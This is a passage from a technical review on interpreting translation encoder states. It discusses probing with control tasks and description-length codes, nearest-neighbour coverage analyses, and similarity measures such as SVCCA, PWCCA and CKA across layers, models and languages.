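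At layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. Averaged over 950,000 words, that is about 0.09 bits per word for the real tags and 0.5 for the random ones, compared with 5.5 for a code that ignores the states. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. Of the 1,000 units in each of the two hidden layers, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

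At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but the code is shorter for the real ones. Across ten probe sizes at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags eight times, but the code was never shorter for them. Code length also varied less than accuracy when Voita and Titov retrained the probes with different random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% at layer 1 and 97.48% at layer 2. The layers of some of the 2017 translation encoders, such as the German one, differed in accuracy by about this much.

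Layer 1 of ELMo is better for parts of speech when judged by code length, but layer 2 is better when judged by selectivity. Both results can be right, because word identity helps to shorten the code but lowers a layer's selectivity. A short code doesn't imply that the encoder derived a tag from the context. The embeddings, which contain no information about context, already reduce the code length for the real tags to 163 kbits, and the first LSTM layer roughly halves that.

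The variational and online codes usually agree. Trained ELMo generally had shorter codes than a version whose upper weights were random. But for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same person or thing, the variational code at layer 2 was shorter for the random network (54.3 kbits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). Code length also depends on the family of probes, the training procedure and the set of labels, so it means little outside a comparison that keeps these fixed.

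### Linear and non-linear probes

Bisazza and Tump preferred linear probes because their accuracy shows how well a flat boundary separates the classes of states. A non-linear probe gave consistent but slightly better results. Linear probes were also the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, but they can miss a property. When the task was to find the word that another depends on, the simplest probe, which multiplies the two words' states through a single weight matrix, scored 89.0%, while one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. Part of that gain probably reflects real syntax, because probes with hidden layers remained more accurate than the simplest one in some settings that limited memorisation.

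*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recommends simple probes unless there is a reason for more complexity. It advises caution when only a non-linear probe succeeds, because the probe may itself compute the property from other features.

Running both linear and non-linear probes can show whether the choice between them matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used both on small networks that had learned artificial sequence tasks. In one transformer layer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the non-linear one 0.969. Where the linear probe scored only 0.560, the non-linear one scored 0.525, so linearity couldn't explain the low score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used large non-linear probes on language models and accepted a result only if it passed a control task. Without that condition, most cases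 in which a probe had learned something from its training data would have been false positives. No such study can rule out that a larger probe would find what a smaller one missed.

Researchers need a simple probe to support a claim that the decoder could easily pick up a property. To argue that the property is absent, they need a powerful probe, and even that probe's failure to find the property is weak evidence.

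### Controls in recent studies

Control tasks are now a standard recommendation. Barez and colleagues list them first among six recommendations, which also include using minimal probes and reporting results across several random seeds and data splits. But according to *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), most studies still evaluate states without statistical baselines.

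Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, closely followed the 2019 method. They gave every word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag, limited the probe to 50 hidden units and tested seven language models on six languages. Selectivity was positive at all layers for every language except Igbo, whose language family is scarce in the models' training data. Random labels for single words don't suit two other tasks they tested, identifying news topics and names, because a topic belongs to the whole article and a name can span several words. Without a suitable control for these tasks, they compared the results with untrained networks.

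Other researchers have adapted the idea to whatever a probe might memorise in their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from successive points in a model's written reasoning, where a probe could succeed just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. All 50 main probes beat this second control.

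Some recent controls test much less. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled three labels across all examples, and accuracy fell to 0.332, which is chance. *Refit the Probe* shuffled labels across sequences, found accuracy at its baseline and reported this as selectivity. But after such a shuffle, nothing in the training data predicts the test labels, so even a probe that memorises perfectly will score at chance. This control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't show whether a probe trained on the real labels has memorised words. Hewitt and Liang drew this distinction in 2019. When a recent paper reports "selectivity", readers need to check what the researchers randomised.

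In some cases a control task adds little. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how language models count the letters in words, tests a linear probe only on words absent from its training data, much as Bisazza and Tump did. It argues that this makes memorisation impossible and the control unnecessary. Testing on unseen words does rule out memorised words, but it doesn't remove other shortcuts. Truong (2026) notes in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that the various remedies address different confounds.

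Small samples are also a problem. *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (2025) used probes on three transformer translators, including NLLB, to predict whether an English passive should stay passive in Chinese. Accuracy was higher in the deeper encoder layers of two of the three. The dataset had 225 sentences, with 20% set aside for testing, so each test sentence changes the accuracy by more than two percentage points. Small differences between layers could easily be due to chance.

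### What the labels stand for

A probe that has memorised nothing may still respond to something other than the property in its labels. Parts of speech go with particular words, passives tend to contain "was" or "by", and subjects usually come early in an English sentence. One remedy is to measure how well a classifier can predict the labels using only such clues. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a language model has seen a test before, requires a comparison with the best classifier that researchers can build from surface features alone. Conneau and colleagues' word-count classifier for tense served the same purpose for sentence encoders. However, researchers can only include the clues they think of.

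In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a network's states from a set of named features instead of predicting a label from the states. If word identity and syntax overlap, an ordinary probe for syntax can score well on the overlap alone. With reconstruction, researchers can measure how much syntax adds when word identity is already among the features. They found that syntactic and lexical features each contributed separately in text and speech transformers. The method still depends on a good list of features, and a feature that helps to reconstruct the states may not affect the network's output.

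Labels can also impose a category on the states. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural proper nouns. They suspected that the probe had found signs of plurality and signs of a name separately and combined them. If so, the tag set supplied the category "plural proper noun" and the probe assembled it. Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that a better probe would have made fewer such mistakes, but fewer mistakes would not show whether the encoder treats plural names as a class.

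A probe can also miss a distinction that the encoder makes. An encoder might keep people, places and months far apart in its states, and a probe for nouns would label all three correctly without revealing that they are separated. Higher accuracy, better controls or shorter codes would not reveal it either, because they all concern the labels that the researcher supplied. In the study of English passives, for instance, the label records a choice that a Chinese translator has to make, rather than a category of English grammar, and the probe could look for it only because a researcher had thought to include it.

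## Comparing encoder states by their nearest neighbours

A list of a state's nearest neighbours can reveal groupings that no researcher thought to label. Ghader and Monz used such lists in 2019 to compare recurrent and transformer translation models. They concluded that transformer states capture more about word meaning and recurrent states more about syntax. The differences they measured are large, but some may have other causes, especially how the method counts repeated words.

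### Early plots and similarity tests

Sutskever and colleagues plotted their LSTM's final states for a few phrases along the two dimensions in which the states varied most. Phrases with similar meanings clustered together, even though the differences in meaning depended mainly on word order, which a model that only counted words would miss. Switching between active and passive made much less difference, so the researchers described the states as "fairly invariant" to voice.

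Shi and colleagues could still easily predict voice from a similar encoder's final state with a linear probe. A property that changes a state only slightly can be invisible in a two-dimensional plot and still be easy to decode.

Hill, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Word Similarity with Neural Machine Translation*, took the English word embeddings from two recurrent translation models, one with attention and one without, and correlated the cosines between many pairs of words with human ratings. On SimLex-999, a dataset in which people rated how similar two things are, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.52, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for three models trained only on English text. On MEN, where looser associations such as "clothes" and "closet" also get high ratings, the best English-only model reached 0.71, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 for the translation models.

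The neighbours differed in the same way. The word nearest to "teacher" was "professor" or "instructor" in the translation models, but "student" or "vocational" in the English-only models. On synonym questions from the TOEFL, a test for learners of English, choosing the answer with the nearest embedding was right 93% of the time for the translation models and 64% to 78% of the time for the English-only models. Training the English-only models on up to 1.1 billion words of Wikipedia did not raise their similarity scores to the level of the translation models.

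Hill and colleagues suggested a reason in an earlier version of the study, *Not All Neural Embeddings are Born Equal* (2014). A translation model with limited capacity can use it more efficiently by giving similar embeddings to words with the same translation. For example, French "gagner" can mean "win" or "earn", and the model's embeddings of these two English words were very close. Opposites hardly ever share a translation, so learning to translate does not make their embeddings similar in this way, although they often occur in the same contexts.

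These results concern the encoder's input, not what it computes from context. Translation encoders did less well when researchers compared vectors for whole sentences. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018) reports how often the nearest neighbour of a photo caption was another caption of the same photo. The rate was 14.6% for the final state of an English–Czech encoder and 19.7% for a vector that combined ordinary word embeddings and ignored word order.

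### How Ghader and Monz measured neighbours

Ghader and Monz examined the encoder state of each word in context. They trained a two-layer LSTM with attention and a six-layer transformer in each direction between English and German. The transformers scored about two BLEU points higher on the 2017 test sets.

The analysis of the 100,000 held-out sentences covered only words that appeared between 10 and 2,000 times, which excluded rare words and the most common function words, such as "the".

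Their main measure is neighbour coverage. For the occurrence of word $w$ at position $j$ of sentence $i$, let $N^H_{w,i,j}$ be the ten neighbours of its state and $L_w$ a reference list of words. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N^H_{w,i,j} \cap L_w|}{|N^H_{w,i,j}|}$$

They used two reference lists. The first contains the ten words whose embeddings are nearest to the embedding of $w$. The second contains the words directly related to $w$ in WordNet, or in its German counterpart GermaNet: synonyms, antonyms, broader terms and narrower terms.

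Suppose the ten states nearest to one occurrence of "teacher" belong to "instructor", "professor", "student", "educator", "tutor", "schoolteacher", "nurse", "driver", "speaker" and "Monday". If the embedding list contains only the first three of these, embedding coverage is 3/10, or 30%. WordNet has "instructor" as a synonym, "educator" as a broader term, and "tutor" and "schoolteacher" as narrower ones, so WordNet coverage is 4/10, or 40%. "Instructor" counts towards both, so the two lists together cover only six of the ten neighbours. "Student" doesn't count towards WordNet coverage, because association is not one of the four relations. "Nurse" and "driver" may be close because they play similar grammatical roles, but neither coverage measure includes that kind of similarity.

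To measure syntax, Ghader and Monz parsed the sentences automatically and took the subtree under the smallest phrase containing each word. They compared it with the subtrees of the word's ten nearest neighbours. In their example, "shots" appears in a noun phrase with an adjective and another noun, and its nearest neighbour is "shots" in a phrase that also has a determiner. They blanked out the words before calculating precision, the share of constituents in the neighbour's subtree that match the original.

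The first language in each pair below is the source language, whose words they compared.

| Measure | English–German, recurrent | English–German, transformer | German–English, recurrent | German–English, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by embedding neighbours | 18% | 37% | 24% | 33% |
| Coverage by WordNet or GermaNet | 24% | 67% | 51% | 74% |
| Parse-subtree precision | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
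| Tag accuracy within subtrees | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The transformer has higher coverage in both source languages, while the recurrent encoder scores higher on syntax. Ghader and Monz noted that this agrees with earlier comparisons of the two designs on specific tasks. The syntactic difference is clear only for English. In German it is 0.01, and without a score for random word pairs it is hard to know how much syntactic similarity a precision of 0.12 represents.

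The results also vary by part of speech. For English nouns, embedding coverage was 14% in the recurrent encoder and 38% in the transformer, but for adverbs the recurrent encoder had slightly higher coverage (36% against 33%). The recurrent encoder's overall GermaNet coverage of 51% is puzzling, because its coverage was 48% for verbs, 28% for nouns, 60% for adjectives and 23% for adverbs. An average of 51% over these four classes would require nouns to make up no more than about 28% of the words and adjectives nearly all the rest, which would be very unusual in German text. Other word classes may have raised the average, but the English results are a safer basis for conclusions about word meaning.

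### Position and reading direction

In the recurrent encoder, both kinds of coverage rose over the first few words of a sentence and fell from about the fifth word onwards. The transformer showed no such fall. Ghader and Monz took this as evidence that recurrence lowers coverage. Later positions exist only in longer sentences, so the curves mix the effects of position and sentence length. However, both encoders processed the same sentences, and only the recurrent one showed the decline.

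A recurrent state joins the outputs of a forward and a backward network, and Ghader and Monz also analysed these two halves separately. Ghader (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phrase-based and Neural Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis, added their parse scores. These are the results for English–German:

| Measure | Forward half | Backward half | Both joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by embedding neighbours | 12% | 24% | 18% |
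| Coverage by WordNet | 18% | 29% | 24% |
| Parse-subtree precision | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Ghader interpreted this to mean that the backward network captures more word meaning and the forward network more context and syntax. Forward coverage by embedding neighbours fell steadily towards the end of the sentence, while backward coverage was almost constant except at the very beginning. The amount of text each network has read therefore cannot be the only reason for the difference in coverage, because backward coverage would then have fallen towards the beginning at a similar rate.

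English word order could be a simpler explanation for the parse scores. Articles and adjectives usually come before the noun, so a forward network has often read most of a noun phrase by the time it reaches the noun, while the backward network has read none of those words. Since the test compares these small phrases, it favours the forward half. Running it on a language where adjectives follow nouns would help to separate the effect of word order from a real specialisation of the two halves, but Ghader reported their separate parse scores only for English.

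Ghader also noticed, while reading through neighbour lists, that some neighbours of words near the start or end of a sentence had nothing in common with them except position. To check this, Ghader divided every sentence into ten equal parts and recorded which part each neighbour came from. The closer a word was to either end, the more its neighbours came from the same part of their own sentences. The forward half of the encoder states showed almost no such bias, so most of it came from the backward half.

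Position also influences neighbours in transformers. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared the position of a word with those of its five nearest neighbours at each layer. The average difference in position grew with depth, but less in a translation encoder than in a language model with the same architecture. Even in the encoder's last layer, the plotted states of "it" were roughly ordered by position.

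### Coverage is not a share of information

Ghader and Monz read the coverage of 18% and 24% in the recurrent encoders as meaning that the embeddings already capture only this share of "the information encoded in the hidden states". The calculation does not support this. Suppose that each state consists of the word's full embedding $e$, with length $a$, followed by a vector $c$ that describes the context, with length $b$. If these lengths are the same for all words, the cosine between two states is

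$$\cos(s,s') = \frac{a^2\cos(e,e') + b^2\cos(c,c')}{a^2+b^2}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=3$, the embeddings contribute 10% of the result and the context 90%. Context would largely determine the neighbours, and embedding coverage could be close to zero. Yet every state would still contain the whole embedding, and a probe could recover the word from it perfectly.

The cut-off at ten neighbours adds another distortion, because a word that drops from tenth to eleventh place counts as a complete miss. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) discusses this problem in a study of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. It compared the neighbours of English sentences with those of their Italian translations. With one sentence representation, the overlap at the last layer was only 0.035, but another similarity measure gave a much higher value. An overlap of 3.5% therefore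 doesn't mean the two sets of states share 3.5% of their information.

Coverage is better understood as a measure of how far the similarities between embeddings, or those in WordNet, determine which states lie closest together. On this reading, the English figures still show a large difference between the two encoders. Context and position influence the neighbours more in the recurrent encoder, while word identity or meaning does so more in the transformer.

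### Repeated words and other explanations

Chance alone can't explain the coverage figures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) analyses the overlap to expect between unrelated sets of neighbours. If each list contains $k$ of the other $n-1$ items, chosen at random, a neighbour in the first list appears in the second with probability $k/(n-1)$, which is also the expected proportion of shared neighbours. With ten neighbours and 10,000 candidate words, it is about 0.1%.

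But chance overlap is an easy baseline to beat. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) calculated that with 2,048 items and ten neighbours, the probability of an overlap of 0.4 or more by chance is about one in $10^{143{,}449}$. It still puts more weight on the pattern of scores across layers than on their absolute size. A stricter baseline for translation encoders would draw random neighbours with the same part of speech, frequency and position as the real ones.

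Repeated words are a more serious problem. A word can occur up to 2,000 times in the analysis, so the nearest neighbours of one occurrence may be other occurrences of the same word, as with "shots". If all ten are, the state clearly preserves the word's identity, but its embedding coverage would be 0% if the embedding list excludes the word itself, as such lists usually do. WordNet groups a word with its synonyms, so the state's WordNet coverage would be 100% if the program keeps the word in that group and 0% if it removes it. Ghader and Monz do not specify whether they removed it.

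Repeated words seem to have counted as matches. English adverbs had 74% WordNet coverage in the transformer, but WordNet gives adverbs no broader or narrower terms, so only synonyms and antonyms could match. Few adverbs have seven or eight of these in ordinary text. Repetition of one or two synonyms, or of the adverb itself, could have raised the figure.

The published variances are consistent with this. If they are in hundredths, as their size suggests, the transformer's WordNet coverage for English had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points around its average of 67%. WordNet must then have covered some lists almost completely and others hardly at all, which is likely if many lists repeat a single word many times.

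Voita and colleagues measured how many of the nearest neighbours of a state in a translation transformer's encoder belonged to the same word. They chose 100 fairly common words and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. To each set they added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the closest embeddings, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". The share of neighbours belonging to the same word fell with depth, but much less than in a language model. They concluded that the translation encoder keeps most of the information about which word it is processing.

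Some of the transformer's lead in WordNet coverage may therefore arise only because its states stay grouped by word. That would be a real difference between the encoders, but a weaker finding than that the transformer represents word meaning better. Removing all occurrences of the original word before choosing the ten neighbours, and counting each remaining word only once, would distinguish between these explanations.

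The amount of text matters for the same reason. With a million sentences instead of 100,000, each word would have about ten times as many occurrences that could crowd out its synonyms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which compares the neighbours of the same items in image and text models, deals with this by keeping the test items fixed while enlarging the pool of possible neighbours. The same check on translation encoders would show how much coverage depends on corpus size.

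Differences in the number of WordNet relations are less of a problem for the main comparison. A word with three related words in the corpus can't reach 40% coverage without repetition, while one with thirty can reach 100%. But both encoders processed the same words, so they face the same limits. The differences do make it unsafe to compare nouns with adverbs, or English with German, since the two languages rely on different databases.

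The recurrent states were twice as long as the transformer's, but this can't explain much of the gap either. The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of candidates, not the length of the vectors. The backward half of the recurrent state is also as long as a transformer state, yet its embedding coverage was 24% against the transformer's 37%, and its WordNet coverage was 29% against 67%. Differences in anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, could also affect which states are nearest.

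The architecture of the networks may matter more. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so the word's embedding can pass directly to the top layer. Ghader and Monz left these residual connections out of their recurrent encoder because earlier research had found that the connections made such encoders worse. They suggested that the simpler path from embedding to state might explain the transformer's higher embedding coverage. If so, an untrained transformer might also have high coverage, and the gap between the encoders would reflect architecture more than learning. Testing both encoders with random weights would have helped to settle this.

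*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) suggests that recurrence itself need not change neighbours very much. It compared transformer language models with state-space models, which, like recurrent networks, carry information forward in a state that they update at each token. Both types have residual connections. For 10,000 tokens, the ten nearest neighbours in one model overlapped highly with those in the other at similar depths. The study also included networks with random weights for comparison. These models predict text instead of translating it, so the evidence is indirect, but it is a reason to test a recurrent translator with residual connections before attributing the 2019 differences to recurrence.

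Finally, Ghader and Monz trained only one model of each type for each translation direction, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. The coverage gaps are large and appear for both source languages, so random variation is unlikely to explain them. Voita and colleagues also found that their results for transformers held across several random initialisations, two language pairs and different amounts of data. The syntactic gap is less certain, because it shrinks from 0.07 for English to 0.01 for German, and a second training run could easily reverse the German result.

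### What neighbours add to probes

Neighbour analysis has these problems, but it fits no weights to labels, so high coverage can't come from a classifier that has memorised words. Researchers still choose the number of neighbours and the measure of distance, but these settings don't adjust automatically to a particular set of labels.

Neighbours also show which similarities dominate the states. A probe for part of speech may reach the same accuracy on two encoders even if one groups words mainly by meaning and the other mainly by position, but the encoders' neighbour lists would look quite different. For example, Ghader found the positional bias by reading the lists and only then designed a measurement for it.

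A score for the whole corpus still depends on outside categories. WordNet coverage counts a related neighbour as a failure if WordNet does not record the relation, so low coverage is weak evidence that an encoder lacks information about meaning.

Neighbours also have practical uses in translation, mostly with decoder states. *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) describes systems that store millions of decoder states, each with the target word that came next. At every step of a new translation, the system finds the nearest stored states, counts each as a vote for its word, and combines the votes with the translator's own probabilities. These neighbours directly influence the output, unlike the encoder neighbours that Ghader and Monz studied.

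Mathewson recently tested meaning relations in NLLB-200's encoder in a way that avoids two weaknesses of the WordNet test. He measured the similarity of every pair among 101 basic concepts, not just the closest neighbours. He then used a database that records when a language has one word for two concepts, as many languages do for skin and bark. The 201 pairs that share a word in at least three language families were 1.43 standard deviations more similar in the encoder than the 3,258 pairs that never do. These unrelated pairs provide the baseline that Ghader and Monz lacked. The difference was still 1.41 standard deviations without identical and historically related word forms, so repeated words can't explain it.

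## Measuring the geometry of encoder states across layers, models and languages

Neighbour coverage compares states one word at a time within a single encoder. Comparing the states of two translation models, or of two layers, is harder because the states don't share coordinates. The 17th number in one encoder's states may be unrelated to the 17th number in another's, so the cosine similarity between the two states is meaningless.

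Early comparisons of languages were visual. In 2017, Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google used t-SNE to plot high-dimensional vectors from inside a multilingual translator in two dimensions. Sentences with the same meaning generally clustered together, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*. But t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close together, so larger distances in the plot are unreliable, and it gives no score that researchers can compare across layers or models. Later studies used measures that score the similarity of two whole sets of states with a single number between 0 and 1.

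### Canonical correlation

Suppose that $n$ words or sentences pass through two encoders. Their states form the rows of two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the $n$ examples. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of directions:

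$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\, s_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Ys_i)$$

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a step before this. A singular value decomposition first discards the directions along which the states hardly vary, usually keeping enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The score is then the average of the remaining $c$ correlations:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i$$

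According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), averaging the squared correlations is also standard. This gives lower numbers, so scores are comparable only if they use the same average.

A plain average treats all directions as equally important. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the correlations were still changing long after a network's performance had levelled off, which suggests that those directions are mostly noise. Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original states:

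$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i = Xw_i$ holds the values of the $i$-th direction for all the examples, and $x_j$ holds the values of unit $j$. Morcos and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which two sets of 200 units shared some dimensions and otherwise contained noise. As the share of noise grew, the plain average increasingly underestimated what the sets had in common. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA was largely unaffected. However, its weights come from only one of the two sets, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ can change the score.

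### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relationships between examples instead of matching up directions. For each encoder, it takes the dot product of every pair of examples' states, which gives two $n \times n$ tables, $XX^T$ and $YY^T$. CKA is the cosine between these tables. With the columns of $X$ and $Y$ centred as before, the simplest version is

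$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^T X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^T X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^T Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

The measures differ in which changes to the states leave the score the same:

| Measure | Changes that do not affect the score | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Shifting, rotating or stretching the states in any direction | Each set is a linear transformation of the other |
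| SVCCA | The same, if the variance cut keeps the same directions | The same, for the directions it keeps |
| PWCCA | Shifting all states or scaling them uniformly | The same, for the directions that carry weight |
| Linear CKA | Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the states | The dot products between examples match, up to scale |

For example, suppose each state consists of two uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, and a second encoder has the same states with the first number multiplied by ten. CCA gives a score of 1, because a linear transformation turns one set into the other. CKA gives 0.71, because the first number dominates the second encoder's dot products.

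When comparing representations, it is reasonable either to ignore stretching or to count it as a difference. One argument for ignoring it, as CCA does, is that the next layer of a network can undo any stretching by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is sensitive to scale, and that networks trained from different random initial weights tend to agree on the directions of greatest variance. A measure that ignores scale can't distinguish networks that match in these directions from networks that match only in minor ones.

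### Sample size, outliers and layer matching

CCA uses no labels, but it fits weights to the data, so it can find correlations that arise by chance. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by linear transformations is useless once the states have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. CCA then generally gives a score of 1, whatever the states contain. Chance also inflates the score when there are more examples than dimensions. For unrelated random states of 1,024 dimensions, the average canonical correlation is about 0.52 with 3,000 examples and about 0.09 with 100,000.

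CKA has a milder version of the same problem. For $n$ examples with unrelated random states of $p$ numbers that vary equally in all directions, the expected score is roughly $p/(n+p)$, which is 0.84 for 512 numbers and 100 examples. A large sample reduces this bias, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) mentions an unbiased variant.

Outliers can affect CKA much more than CCA. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 random 100-dimensional states have a CKA of about 0.09. Adding one example whose state in both sets is 20 times as long as the others raises this to about 0.90, because the formula squares the outlier's very large dot products. The average canonical correlation rises by only about 0.01. A high CKA may therefore come from a few unusual tokens, which researchers can check by removing the longest states or scaling all states to the same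 length.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether the measures could match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random initial weights, then checked how often the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. They used small image classifiers and English–German transformer translators, whose encoders had 12 sublayers. They took the translators' states at four points within each sublayer, using about 76,000 tokens.

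| Measure | Correct matches, image networks | Correct matches, translation encoders |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA (plain average) | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 99.1% | 89–98% |

CKA's clear advantage on image networks doesn't carry over to translation encoders. Linear CKA did worse than PWCCA at three of the four points. The Gaussian version, which emphasises pairs of examples that are close together, did very well with the setting shown here, but fell to between 71% and 77% with a narrower kernel. Layer matching is a useful check, but a measure can match layers correctly even if we learn nothing about language from its scores.

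*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can be too sensitive to differences in architecture and so underestimate how similar two networks are. SVCCA may have the same problem. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both measures grouped recurrent networks by architecture, even when the networks were trained on the same task. A low similarity score between an LSTM translator and a transformer would therefore be weak evidence that they had learned different things about language.

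Similarity can also come from architecture alone, so untrained networks are an important baseline. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on two different datasets had similar early layers but were much less similar to untrained networks, so training must explain most of the resemblance. Studies of translation encoders have rarely included this comparison.

### A hundred languages in one encoder

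Kudugunta et al. (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, used SVCCA to compare languages within a single translation model. Their transformer had 375 million parameters and was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs between English and 102 other languages. They used nearly 3,000 sentences with translations in every language. They averaged the states of each sentence's tokens and compared these averages, because words in different languages don't line up one to one.

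Languages clustered by family, and often by branches within a family. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even at the embeddings, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic script and the Croatian in Latin, so the two shared no subwords. Elsewhere, script mattered more at the embeddings than at the top of the encoder. These are the closest languages to three of the source languages, in order:

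| Language | At the embeddings | At the top of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Yiddish | Lao, German, Thai | German, Norwegian, Danish |
| Urdu | Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto | Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali |
| Basque | Indonesian, Javanese, Portuguese | Portuguese, Spanish, Galician |

Basque has no known relatives, so its position can't reflect ancestry. Kudugunta and colleagues suggested that it reflects borrowing from neighbouring languages. But the training text came from the web, where languages spoken in the same region may also share topics. Kudugunta and colleagues raised this possibility for Sinhala, an Indo-Aryan language whose closest neighbour at the top of the encoder was Tamil, an unrelated language also spoken in Sri Lanka.

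When the target was English, the states of different source languages became more similar from layer to layer. When English was the source, its states diverged depending on the target language, which a marker at the start of each sentence specified. To check whether averaging over sentences had affected these results, the researchers repeated part of the analysis on individual tokens, with only a crude alignment between languages. In this analysis, the clusters were less distinct, and the English states no longer diverged in the top layer. The researchers thought this might be an artefact of the crude alignment.

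The sizes of the scores are hard to interpret. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) puts the similarity between source languages at about 0.5 to 0.6. States in a transformer of this type have 1,024 numbers, and with 3,000 examples, unrelated random states of that size would score about 0.52 by chance. SVCCA drops low-variance directions, which lowers this chance level, for example to 0.35 if it keeps 500 directions, but Kudugunta and colleagues did not report how many it kept. If the number differed between layers, that could explain part of the rise in similarity. Shuffling the sentences of one language and recalculating the score would have given a suitable baseline. The clusters are better evidence, because chance correlations wouldn't place Yiddish next to German.

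Kudugunta and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained model separately on each of 12 language pairs and used SVCCA to measure how much each language's states changed. Larger changes were associated with larger losses in BLEU. Languages with a lot of training data changed little, as did languages related to the one used for fine-tuning. The exception was fine-tuning on Nyanja, a Bantu language with little data, which harmed all languages to about the same extent. The embeddings hardly changed in any of these experiments, with correlations above 0.98, so the changes occurred in the layers above. The link with BLEU is more informative than a similarity score alone, but it doesn't prove that changes in the encoder caused the losses, because fine-tuning also altered the decoder.

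### Translation and language modelling compared

Voita and colleagues used PWCCA to study how the training task affects a transformer's states. They trained three models with the same architecture, data and initial weights: a translation encoder, a language model that predicted the next word from the preceding ones, and a masked language model that predicted words hidden or replaced in the input. They compared states of 512 numbers over more than 100,000 tokens, so their results had little of the chance inflation that complicates the multilingual study.

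Models trained on different tasks differed much more than models trained on the same task from different random weights. The translation encoder was closer to the masked model than to the next-word model. This may be partly because the translation encoder and the masked model can use the whole sentence, while the next-word model can use only the preceding words. Comparing the translation encoder with the next-word model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on translation.

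In the translation encoder, each layer changed the states less than the one before, while the language models showed no such steady decline. To find out what was changing, Voita and colleagues grouped five million states of common tokens into 10,000 clusters and used these to estimate the mutual information between a token's state and its identity. In the next-word model, this information fell sharply with depth as the states came to represent the next word instead. It fell much less in the translation encoder, whose decoder still needs information about which word to translate. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token's identity.

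This recovery is possible because a token's state can regain information from other tokens' states. However, the estimates depend on the clustering, and Voita and colleagues acknowledged that mutual information is difficult to estimate for vectors of this size. Their separate analysis of nearest neighbours produced very similar results, which makes the finding more convincing.

Voita and colleagues also measured how much tokens influence each other. At a chosen layer, they prevented the other tokens from attending to one token, then used PWCCA to measure how much the others' states changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than common ones, and their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder. This extreme influence disappeared in a translation model trained with 10% of its input tokens replaced at random. They therefore attributed it to overfitting, so not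 every regularity in an encoder's geometry reflects something translation requires.

### Anisotropy and its corrections

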